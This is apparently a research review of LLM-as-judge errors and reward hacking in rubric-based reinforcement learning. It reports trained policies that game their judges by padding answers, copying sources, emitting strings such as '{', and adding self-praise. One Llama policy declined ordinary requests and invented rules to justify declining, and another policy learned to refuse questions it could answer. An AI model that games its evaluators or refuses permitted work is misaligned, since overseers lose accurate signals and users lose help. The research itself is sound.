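The judge followed its rubric, which classed a specific contact, clause or amount as fabricated if neither the reference nor the question supported it. The expert's rubric allowed reasonable additions that didn't contradict the reference. Neither received the retrieved documents separately, so the judge lacked the evidence, and under its rubric missing evidence counted as proof of fabrication. The expert's score doesn't prove that the rates were correct either.

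The rubric can't be the whole explanation. Compared with answers without tools, the judge's scores for tool-based answers dropped relative to the expert's by 1.6 points on invented facts, 1.2 on empathy and 1.4 on conciseness, and the rule on missing facts doesn't apply to empathy or conciseness. The judge may have lowered an answer's scores on every criterion when the answer appeared to contain invented facts. Or the expert, who compared all seven answers to a question side by side, may have been more generous to the best ones. Yang and colleagues didn't rerun the judge with the expert's rule, which would help to separate these explanations.

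The judge and the expert ranked the seven systems almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93. But the judge ranked the documents-only version first (6.04, against 5.80 for the full assistant), while the expert preferred the full assistant (7.74 against 7.16). A developer who relied on the judge would have picked the version the expert considered worse. In training, the same rubric would reward a policy for leaving out useful details that are missing from the reference.

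### Remedies

Yang and colleagues recommend setting an explicit rule for facts that the reference doesn't contain, or giving the judge the retrieved passages, but they tested neither. Ma and colleagues tested DeRef, a method for supplying a better reference. A separate model reads the full history without the proposed value, then writes down what the value should be and where it comes from. The judge receives this note with its usual shortened input.

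DeRef raised AUROC for all four judges on all three test sets, by 0.014 to 0.221. On ComplexFuncBench, Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.789 with the shortened input and 0.855 with the full history. It scored 0.903 when allowed to reason at length over the full history, but 0.951 with the shortened input and a DeRef note. On FCRB-Relocate, where hiding the right entry had reduced every judge to chance or worse, the notes restored AUROC to at least 0.984.

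The note helps judges by working out the answer for them, as well as by restoring missing text. In a test on 142 correct default values, repeating the default and listing related words from the request changed the acceptance rate by at most about 6 percentage points. A note that explained why the default applied raised acceptance to between 73% and 88%, even when the judges already had the information.

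The judge's verdicts depend on whoever writes the note. On the two test sets whose errors came from real models, replacing the correct value in a note with a wrong one lowered acceptance of correct values by 15 to 57 points and raised acceptance of wrong values by 20 to 58. Hiding the proposed value from the note-writer reduces one source of error. On ComplexFuncBench, a note-writer that saw a wrong proposal endorsed it 6.6% of the time, compared with 1.1% for one that didn't see it. Hiding the value doesn't protect against evidence that the policy has altered.

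Rules about evidence can also reduce false alarms. On 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required the judge to cite one for each complaint. False alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of errors found fell by half a percentage point. Stating the specific requirements for an answer removed more false alarms, an average of about 3.6 per error-free answer across the combinations they tested, but didn't help the judge find more errors. SAURON goes further than requiring citations by comparing each claim with its cited source.

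When a model acts on another model's report, a bad report can be worse than no report. Kumar and colleagues had two models revise answers to instructions with constraints that a program could test, such as a word limit. Before revision, the answers met 84% of the constraints. After the models revised using reports from a judge that couldn't read the instructions, the answers met only 70%, because the models fixed 90 constraints and broke 331 others. When the models were told to revise without a report, the answers met 87%. They met 88% with reports from a judge that could read the instructions, and 90% with an exact list of failures from the program.

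A judge in a real product would usually have the user's request, but it might not have the rules in the system's instructions. In an exploratory run on 300 responses, the judge was given the user's request with the constraints removed. Revisions based on its reports still caused an 8-percentage-point drop in the share of constraints met, and two repeat runs gave almost the same result.

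## What happens when a model is trained against a rubric judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measures how often a policy learns to exploit its judge's errors. The team trained a policy at Scale AI, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one, and then used a panel of other judges to look for undeserved rewards.

Each of these judges read a question, a written answer and a rubric, and marked every criterion as met or unmet. None of them used tools or chose its own checks.

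### Two training judges and a reference panel

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, learned from 12,519 medical questions in some runs and 19,806 science questions in others. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and each answer earned the share of the rubric's weight that the judge credited:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise.

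The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and it never supplied rewards. Its members used the same rubrics and grading prompt as the training judge, so any difference between their verdicts and the training judge's comes from the judges themselves.

Mahmoud and colleagues chose the two training judges by comparing how often seven candidates agreed with the panel's majority vote on answers from the untrained policy. They picked GPT-4o mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. GPT-5 agreed with the panel slightly more often than GPT-OSS-120B, and Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed far less often than GPT-4o mini, so the two judges are not the ends of the range, although the paper describes them that way. The choice is still realistic because GPT-4o mini costs much less to run and many developers train with cheap judges.

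### Counting undeserved credit

Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions. Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge credited at that point but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}\, J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}}$$

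For criterion $k$ of question $i$, $N$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40%. A credit that only two panel members reject doesn't count as rejected.

| Run | Agreement with panel before training | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
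|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 82.9% | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Even a judge that agrees with the panel on 92% of criteria is wrong about roughly one in five of the new credits it gives. Overall agreement includes many easy rejections, but training acts on the new credits.

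The rate with the weak judge could have risen without the judge making more mistakes over time. Suppose the judge wrongly credits 40 new criteria in every interval. If the policy also learns to meet 60 criteria in an early interval, the rate is 40%. If it learns to meet only 20 in a later one, the rate rises to 67%.

The rewards are clearer evidence. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising. Training with the weak judge did improve the policy at first, but from about the middle of the run the gains appeared only in that judge's scores. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, reached higher panel rewards, but their exploitation rates rose by a similar amount.

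Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the two medical policies on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The untrained model scored 0.214. The weak-judge policy peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper puts the loss at a quarter). The strong-judge policy reached 0.319 at step 350 and then stayed roughly level, ending at 0.316, although the paper describes it as improving to the end. Each configuration had only one training run, so small differences between scores could be due to chance.

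The exploitation that remained with the strong judge is harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges' verdicts with those of medical and science experts, using the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, and the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2 on medicine and 80.1 on science. By this measure, the panel is no more accurate than the strong judge, so some of the credits it rejected may have been deserved. The case against the weak judge, GPT-4o mini, is stronger because it scored only 76.3 and 74.5. The panel's main advantage is that the policy never trained on its verdicts.

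### How judges credit criteria that the answer fails

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of the 53,447 undeserved credits in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the explanations. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit when the answer met only some parts of a criterion. For example, it might credit an answer that gives only a drug's dose when the criterion also requires the main side effect. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer never stated, such as the reason for a recommendation. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea, or merely the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

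The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy seems to have produced more of the kinds of answers that judges already misread, rather than finding a new way to mislead them. However, GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, and its instructions assumed that the training judge was wrong, so it would have produced an explanation even where the panel had made the mistake.

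A judge's score on RuVerBench may overstate its accuracy on rubrics like those in the Scale experiment, because Peng and colleagues left out criteria that combined several independent conditions. Criteria of this kind caused the largest group of errors in that experiment.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A policy can also earn undeserved rewards from a judge that makes no mistakes. Suppose a medical rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine that each require a particular fact and one that requires the answer to contain no errors. An answer with five of the facts and no errors scores 0.6, while an answer with eight of the facts and a dangerously wrong dose scores 0.8. Without the criterion about errors, the wrong dose would not lower the score.

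The rubrics in the Scale experiment resemble this example. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that those rewarding an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those requiring it to be correct or to avoid something carried 8.6%. Listing desirable content is easier than listing the ways an answer can go wrong, which are too many to write down.

To test the effect, the researchers compared the original model with the final medical policy from the strong-judge run on 500 questions. When the three panel models judged by the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. When the same models judged without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated both on a scale from 1 to 7:

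| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The policy met more of the criteria that require content (42.5% by weight, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the others. Overall quality, as scored by GPT-5.4, fell with both judges, but less with the strong one. With the weak and strong judges respectively, it fell by 2.26 and 0.95 points in medicine, and by 1.65 and 0.31 in science.

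The rubric-free judges' prompt, however, told them to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer, and it based the correctness rating largely on the number of false claims. In the researchers' analysis, answers that met more of the content criteria contained more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were incorrect was about the same. The correctness ratings may therefore be lower mainly because longer answers make more claims, rather than because the policy became less careful. A patient might still reasonably mind the additional mistakes.

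No human experts compared the two sets of answers, and judges without a rubric can also be wrong. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test of judges on long research reports, describes a case where three judges preferred the report that the benchmark's rubric ranked lower. The paper attributes the mistake to the judges' own criteria, such as recent citations and concrete test results, which weren't in the rubric. The rubric gave the most weight to an explanation that only the better report provided.

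The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench questions, where 22.5% of the rubric weight is on correctness and avoidance. By majority vote, the rubric-free judges preferred the original on about 57% of the questions with a clear winner. The smaller gap fits the explanation that missing criteria cause the problem, but the researchers didn't test this by training a policy with better-balanced rubrics.

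### Rewards for padding and copying

Stronger evidence comes from a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a policy explained decisions by citing the features behind them. One flawed training reward tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, with no penalty for citing too many. The policy learned to cite unnecessary features, in one case listing eight when only three determined the decision. The flawed reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. By contrast, a policy trained with a language-model judge on the same task reached a true reward of 0.865, almost the same as one trained on the exact reward (0.871).

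A similar problem affects systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Developers want the answers to be faithful, meaning that the documents support them. An easy way to estimate this is to measure the share of sentences that an automated checker finds supported. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), the checker rejected the model's own sentences 3.2 to 3.7 times as often as sentences it copied from the documents. If the checker rejects 10% of copied sentences and 35% of the model's own, for example, a half-copied answer scores 77.5% and a fully copied one scores 90%, even though the model hasn't become any better at writing supported sentences.

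Common remedies for copying caused other problems. A penalty for moving away from the original model kept copying at its earlier level, but the trained model declined more than twice as many questions, and its answers became shorter and less informative. A direct penalty on copying made the model decline most questions. The paper's own method, Authored-Sentence Credit, directs the training signal to the sentences the model writes itself. In the median setting, the error rate in those sentences fell by 38% according to an independent judge, and the model wrote 46% more supported sentences of its own. Human annotators confirmed the lower error rate.

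Checking each claim for accuracy doesn't prevent padding either. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reruns FactGRPO, a training method whose reward counts supported claims and gives little weight to relevance. In both the first run and the repeat, the reward rose as the policy added true but irrelevant claims.

Rubric rewards can produce real gains when the policy has less opportunity to pad answers. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), a policy learned to rewrite search queries, and a separate model with fixed weights answered from the results, so the policy couldn't earn credit by making the answers longer. The improvements held up when two rubric-free judges from different model families scored the answers.

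### A warning signal from the policy itself

Running three frontier models on every criterion throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a signal that needs no judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write ten answers $o$ to each test question $x$, and compare how likely the policy finds each answer with and without the rubric $C$ in view:

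$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, C)\right]$$

Each log-probability is an average per token. The gap is normally negative because the policy is more likely to write these answers when it can read the rubric. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write them without seeing it.

The comparison works because the untrained policy already follows a rubric well when it has one. The panel scored it 0.75 on medicine with the rubric in its prompt and 0.25 without it. No trained policy came close to 0.75 without the rubric.

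With the weak judge, the gap moved towards zero until about the middle of training, then stalled or reversed. With the strong judge, it kept moving towards zero until the end. In all four runs, the gap reached its best value within 100 steps of the highest panel reward. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of training, so it did not show when panel reward had peaked earlier. In three medical runs with the weak judge and policies of different sizes, stopping at the gap's best value gave a panel reward at most 0.13 points out of 100 below the highest, while stopping at the training judge's highest reward gave one 0.45 to 1.81 points below. A developer would have to save earlier versions of the policy, because a peak can only be recognised after it has passed.

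The gap can't reveal a missing criterion, because it measures progress towards answers that the policy writes to satisfy the rubric. With the strong medical judge, the gap kept improving while the policy was becoming worse than the original, according to rubric-free judges. It can show developers that a policy has stopped learning the rubric, but they need another test to check whether the rubric has the right criteria.

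### Judges that reason before they score

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a judge that reasons before scoring is a safer source of rewards. They treated GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in the Scale experiment, as the gold standard and had it score answers from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some learned to predict the score directly. Others first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, then were trained with reinforcement learning to score accurately. The researchers used these smaller judges to train policies and had the gold-standard judge score the policies' answers.

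Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually earned high rewards from that judge and low scores from the gold standard. Larger judges only delayed the decline in gold-standard scores. The policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters scored well with both their judge and the gold standard. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

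| Training judge | Agreement with gold standard | Policy according to gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, without imitation | 85.10 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 85.94 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitation | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation | 89.34 | High scores |

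Agreement measured before training poorly predicts these outcomes. The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to reward hacking, and two 4B judges whose agreement differed by less than a point led to opposite results. The rubrics for the 14B judge came from the gold-standard judge itself, so good criteria were not enough to prevent reward hacking.

The high scores were another form of reward hacking. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of the Llama-3.1-8B policy and found that it was no longer doing the tasks. It declined ordinary requests, made up a rule to justify declining, and added text that praised its own response. All of the more than 100 outputs they inspected followed this strategy. The gold-standard judge accepted these outputs even after the researchers changed its instructions several times to guard against the strategy.

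The strategy also misled a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares answers, this small policy beat the baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's difficult general requests. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compares two answers, used a related strategy and scored 90.8% and 86.2% on the two parts. The Qwen-based policies didn't do as well on the benchmark.

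The imitation stage may explain why the reasoning judges seemed better. A judge that learns the gold standard's reasoning probably learns its weaknesses too, so an output that exploits those weaknesses gets a high score from both. Reasoning judges without that stage had weaknesses of their own, which the gold standard could recognise. If so, the experiment shows that a reference judge can miss reward hacking when it shares the training judge's errors, not that reasoning makes a judge harder to exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues reduced that risk by using three models from different families, though such models can still make the same mistakes.

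The result also limits what the Scale experiment can show about strong judges. The policies trained with reasoning judges improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before their scores rose sharply, while the Scale runs ended before step 500. Steps in the two experiments aren't directly comparable, and a rubric that requires specific facts is harder to satisfy by declining the task. Still, a policy that hasn't exploited a judge's weakness by the end of a short run could do so in a longer one. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict which weaknesses a policy will exploit by testing the judge before training starts.

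### When a judge rejects good work

The experiments described so far concern undeserved rewards, but wrongly rejecting correct answers can also teach a policy a lasting habit. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two small models to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. The judges had no reference answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

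At the usual threshold of 50%, one judge accepted so many wrong answers that the policies learned to answer everything. Raising the threshold made them more careful, but at the strictest setting the policy also learned to refuse questions it could answer. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the policy replied "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known, while still answering questions about present-day countries. When the researchers prevented it from writing "I don't know", it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly.

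Yue and Vance confirmed the cause by copying another judge's verdicts and changing only those on the 12 answers. With none of the 12 rejected, the policy refused 31% of the questions about former-state capitals that it could previously answer. It refused 85% with four rejected and 97% with all 12 rejected. The loss didn't show up in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent it, because the judges shared the same doubt.

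A judge's mistakes about individual answers had much less effect on new questions. During training, a judge rewarded wrong answers from the policy trained against it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points. Mistakes therefore carry over to new questions when the policy can recognise the kind of task they affect. These policies could always choose a safe alternative worth half a point, so a policy without one might react differently to the same rejections.

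### Implications for judges that choose their own checks

Missing criteria should cause the same problem for a judge with tools. If a judge searches medical databases to verify each criterion in a rubric, and the rubric doesn't mention false doses, nothing prompts the judge to check the doses. SAURON and Gandalf both work from supplied criteria, so validating evidence or accessing files would not fill such a gap. VeriCUA's Judge writes its own checks, so it could in principle catch what a rubric omits. But if it regularly omits the same check, the policy can benefit just as it would from a missing criterion.

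Tools should reduce some errors in applying a rubric. A judge that must cite a source for each claim would be less likely to credit an answer for something it never stated. Citations help less when a criterion has several parts, because a judge can cite sound evidence for one part and leave the rest unchecked. Most of SAURON's disagreements with human labels were about wording, so better evidence would not fix all of them.

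Whether misleading text works on a tool-using judge depends on what the judge inspects. A policy's praise for its own work doesn't change whether a file exists, and in the small test by Setia and colleagues, the agent's narration didn't affect a judge that saw only the final state. Misleading text can still sway a judge that also reads the trace, or one that scores essays or medical advice, where the text is the work itself. In the study by Brown and colleagues, false expert opinions reversed some verdicts even though the judges could inspect the environment.

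The findings about blind spots are likely to matter more for judges that choose their own checks, because these judges can also skip the right check. If a judge always skips the scanned invoices in a spending report, the policy can learn that pattern. If a judge instead rejects work whenever a check on a certain type of file returns nothing, the policy could learn to avoid that type of file altogether.

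Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate would need one change to measure this, because their panel read the same text as the training judge. A tool-using judge and its reference panel could run different checks and disagree because they saw different evidence. To distinguish this from errors in reading or weighing evidence, researchers could save the final state of each attempt and have the panel examine every new credit twice, first using only the evidence that the training judge collected and then running its own checks. A rejection the first time would suggest that the training judge misread or misweighed its evidence, while a rejection only the second time would suggest that it missed a check it should have run.

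## Which flaws in a judge get exploited

A judge can have high average accuracy on ordinary work and still have a flaw that ruins training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* describes two small judges that check a policy's answers to maths problems against the correct ones. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers than its base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (0.979 against 0.933). But it accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the base model. In training on hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three.

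Testing a judge on ordinary answers can't reveal this flaw, because a policy hardly ever answers "{" unprompted. The researchers searched 174,760 responses from the untrained policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, for 14 patterns of this kind, such as gibberish, a bare claim that the answer is correct, and the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. Only 19 responses matched.

### The exposure score

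Training can reinforce a flawed output only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. For a pattern $f$, the exposure score multiplies the two rates:

$$E_f = N \times p_f \times \text{FPR}_f$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses in each training step, $p_f$ is the share of the policy's responses that show the pattern (its propensity), and $\text{FPR}_f$ is the judge's false-positive rate on the pattern. The exposure is the number of undeserved rewards that the pattern should receive per step when training starts. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the policy produces only 0.5% of the time has an exposure of 1.2. A pattern that the judge accepts 40% of the time and the policy produces 3% of the time has an exposure of 3.1, so the policy should exploit the second pattern first.

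Both rates can be measured before training. To measure the false-positive rate, the researchers submitted a fixed example of each pattern as the answer to 471 problems and counted how often the judge accepted it. To measure the propensity, they had the policy answer 250 problems 16 times each and used a program to count how often each pattern appeared.

At its natural propensities, the policy would have had an exposure below 0.03 even against a judge that accepted every pattern. The researchers therefore raised the propensities by first fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 examples, about a quarter of which were the patterns and the rest the policy's own correct answers. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers rotated these shares across three starting policies, so that the pattern exploiting a given flaw in a judge could be common in one policy's answers and rare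 in another's.

They trained these policies in 33 runs against seven judges, and ran three more without planted patterns as controls. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of test outputs that showed it, were wrong and were still marked correct by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive tests. This happened in 12 runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in six and the highest propensity in two. In five, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

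The 12 runs came from only three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. The false-positive rate predicted whether a policy would exploit a pattern at all nearly as well as exposure did (AUROC 0.937 against 0.974 on the main set of judges). Exposure was more useful for predicting which pattern the policy would exploit first. Six more runs tested this with two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. The researchers chose each pair so that one of the two rates alone would predict the wrong pattern, and exposure predicted the correct one in all six runs.

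### Hard tasks and later takeovers

All the exploitation occurred on problems that the untrained policy solved only once or twice in eight attempts, where, as in the spending-report example, an undeserved reward has the largest effect. If the judge accepts a share $m$ of all attempts, a response that shows the pattern has an expected advantage of roughly

$$\frac{\text{FPR}_f - m}{\sqrt{m(1-m)}}$$

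which is positive only if the judge accepts the pattern more often than it accepts the policy's average attempt. On the hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of responses early in training. A string that fools the judge 63% of the time then has an expected advantage of about +1.0. On the easy problems the judges accepted about 64%, which puts the same string at −0.02, so the policy gains nothing from it.

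The condition also explains the one wrong prediction in four further runs, in which the researchers had a rule reject one pattern. The pattern with the highest remaining exposure had a false-positive rate of 30%, barely above the 26% average, and the policy never exploited it. In two of the four runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the original run. The policy exploited another pattern instead, so the first exploitation was delayed by only 10 and 20 steps.

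Exposure measured at the start doesn't predict what happens later, because a flaw that is too rare to matter at first may dominate in the end. As the first pattern spreads, the average acceptance rate rises towards the rate for that pattern, and only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can still gain. In three of the four two-pattern runs where the first pattern to spread had the lower false-positive rate, the other pattern had replaced it by step 300.

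These experiments used one small policy, one kind of task and a list of patterns that other researchers had already published. The propensities were also artificially planted, though fine-tuning can introduce bad habits by accident. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of errors in automated rewards, describes six models trained on another model's recorded work, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six models began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

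### Comparing flawed judges with an exact one

Exposure predicts where a policy will find an undeserved reward, but not how much worse the policy's work becomes. Measuring that requires the true reward for every attempt. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, where a policy learned to pad its explanations, obtained the true reward by using a task small enough to compute completely. The policy explains the decisions of a program that allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so the researchers could check them all.

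A set of features is sufficient if the decision stays the same whatever values the other features take. It is a minimal reason if no feature can be dropped. The exact reward combines precision $P$, the share of cited features that belong to any minimal reason, with recall $R$, the share of one minimal reason that the explanation covers (taking the best match):

$$r^* = \frac{2PR}{P+R} - \text{penalties}$$

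The penalties apply to overlong explanations and to wrong decisions. Suppose the only minimal reason has three features and the policy cites those three plus five others. Precision is 3/8, recall is 1, and the reward is 0.55. A judge that tests only whether the cited set is sufficient would give this explanation full marks.

The researchers built seven kinds of flawed judge and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against each. Before training, they measured each judge's selection error, which is the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half. The policy's true reward was 0.731 before this training. If the table lists two final rewards for a judge, they come from two runs.

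| Training judge | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Tests only whether the cited set is sufficient | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Measures only recall | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Tests only the stated decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
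| Can't tell similar features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model reads the citations | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The policy padded its explanations when trained against the judges that ignored needless features. When the judge tested only the decision, nearly every attempt earned full marks, so 137 of 150 training steps produced no signal. Random misreadings weakened the signal, and at a misreading rate of 15% the policy ended up worse than it began. The last three judges in the table did little or no harm.

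Those three judges were often wrong about the level of the reward but usually right about which explanation was better. The group-normalised advantage removes errors of level. If a judge reports $\tilde{r} = a\,r^* + b$ with $a > 0$, then

$$\tilde{A}_i = \frac{(a\,r^*_i + b) - (a\,\text{mean}(r^*) + b)}{a\,\text{std}(r^*)} = A_i$$

and the policy receives exactly the same training signal as from the true reward. The judge with a missing rule scored explanations more than 0.3 too low late in training, yet its policies did about as well as those trained on the exact reward. Agreement with the true score would have made this judge look far worse than it was.

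The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with different software, models and settings. The four patterns recurred in both repeats that included every kind of judge. The sufficiency judge caused harm in all ten runs, but the harm ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. Selection error therefore helps to predict what kind of damage a judge will do, but not how much.

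### Why language-model judges were harmless here and not elsewhere

The language-model judge in this experiment, a version of Claude Haiku, caused no harm, which seems to contradict the many cases in which policies hacked such judges. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, 94% of a policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another, 5 of 10 runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

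Those judges decided whether the whole answer was correct, so a single string that fooled them earned the full reward. Claude Haiku only identified which features an explanation cited, and a formula calculated the score. Padding still reduced precision, and an empty explanation had no citations to count. Policies did exploit the rubric judges in the Scale study, which had to decide whether a paragraph met a written requirement, a judgment that is easier to get wrong.

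The result with Claude Haiku also comes from a single run of 150 steps. The researchers measured its selection error on texts they had prepared, which wouldn't expose a flaw that only an unusual output triggers. The experiment supports giving a language model a narrow reading task inside a fixed formula, but provides little evidence that a judge with more discretion would be as safe.

### Random and exploitable errors

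A judge's errors are random if its chance of being wrong depends only on whether the work is good. The average reward for good work then exceeds the average for bad work by Youden's $J$, the denominator in the pass-rate correction. Random errors therefore shrink the difference but don't reverse it as long as $J$ is positive. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B rose from 5% to 72% on a maths benchmark when the reward was reversed on 40% of questions ($J = 0.2$), compared with 76% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when the reward was reversed on 30%.

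A policy can exploit a judge's error only if the error depends on something in the output that the policy can learn to produce. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a judge wrongly accepted answers to arithmetic problems if they contained a trigger word. The policy's final accuracy was 0.6% with the trigger "python" and 64.3% with "Certainly", compared with 85.6% when the judge made no errors. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. The damage depended on how often the policy used the trigger at the start and how much advantage the trigger brought. The exposure score is based on a later version of this idea.

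Some systematic errors aren't exploitable. One policy trained on programming problems with weak tests earned more reward than it deserved, but its accuracy on new problems didn't suffer, and the undeserved rewards didn't become more common over 800 training steps. The tests accepted some wrong programs but didn't reward a habit that the policy could repeat.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. The exact-reward experiment limits this claim, because the noisy judges' random misreadings did as much damage as the exploitable flaws. That test was severe, since misreading each of ten features 15% of the time distorts about 80% of scores. Accuracy is also still somewhat useful as a coarse filter. In one study in the synthesis, judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started, and judges that were at least 92% accurate improved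 it.

### Planting a bias and detecting its effect

A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL that adds one known bias to an ordinary rubric judge:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

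The bonus indicator $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds the chosen feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main runs. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and medical tasks with each of four features: particular words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise and a set format. They counted hacking as starting at the step when the biased and unbiased scores had clearly separated and the feature had become common among high-scoring outputs.

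The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The table shows when hacking began and how strongly the feature was associated with good work in the first 60 steps. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful answers.

| Task | Bias | Odds ratio | Start of hacking (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
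| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medicine | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medicine | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, the policy found a bias sooner when the feature was more common in good answers, probably because training reinforced the feature along with those answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the other two runs showed no hacking because the policy hardly ever produced the feature. This explanation fits the exposure score, since the bonus was the same size in every run. Six cases are too few to rule out other explanations, and the runs were too short to show that the policy would never have found the other two biases.

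Once discovered, a bias spread faster the more easily the policy could satisfy it. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the required format 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time. The format spread much more slowly than the other features, whatever the size of the bonus.

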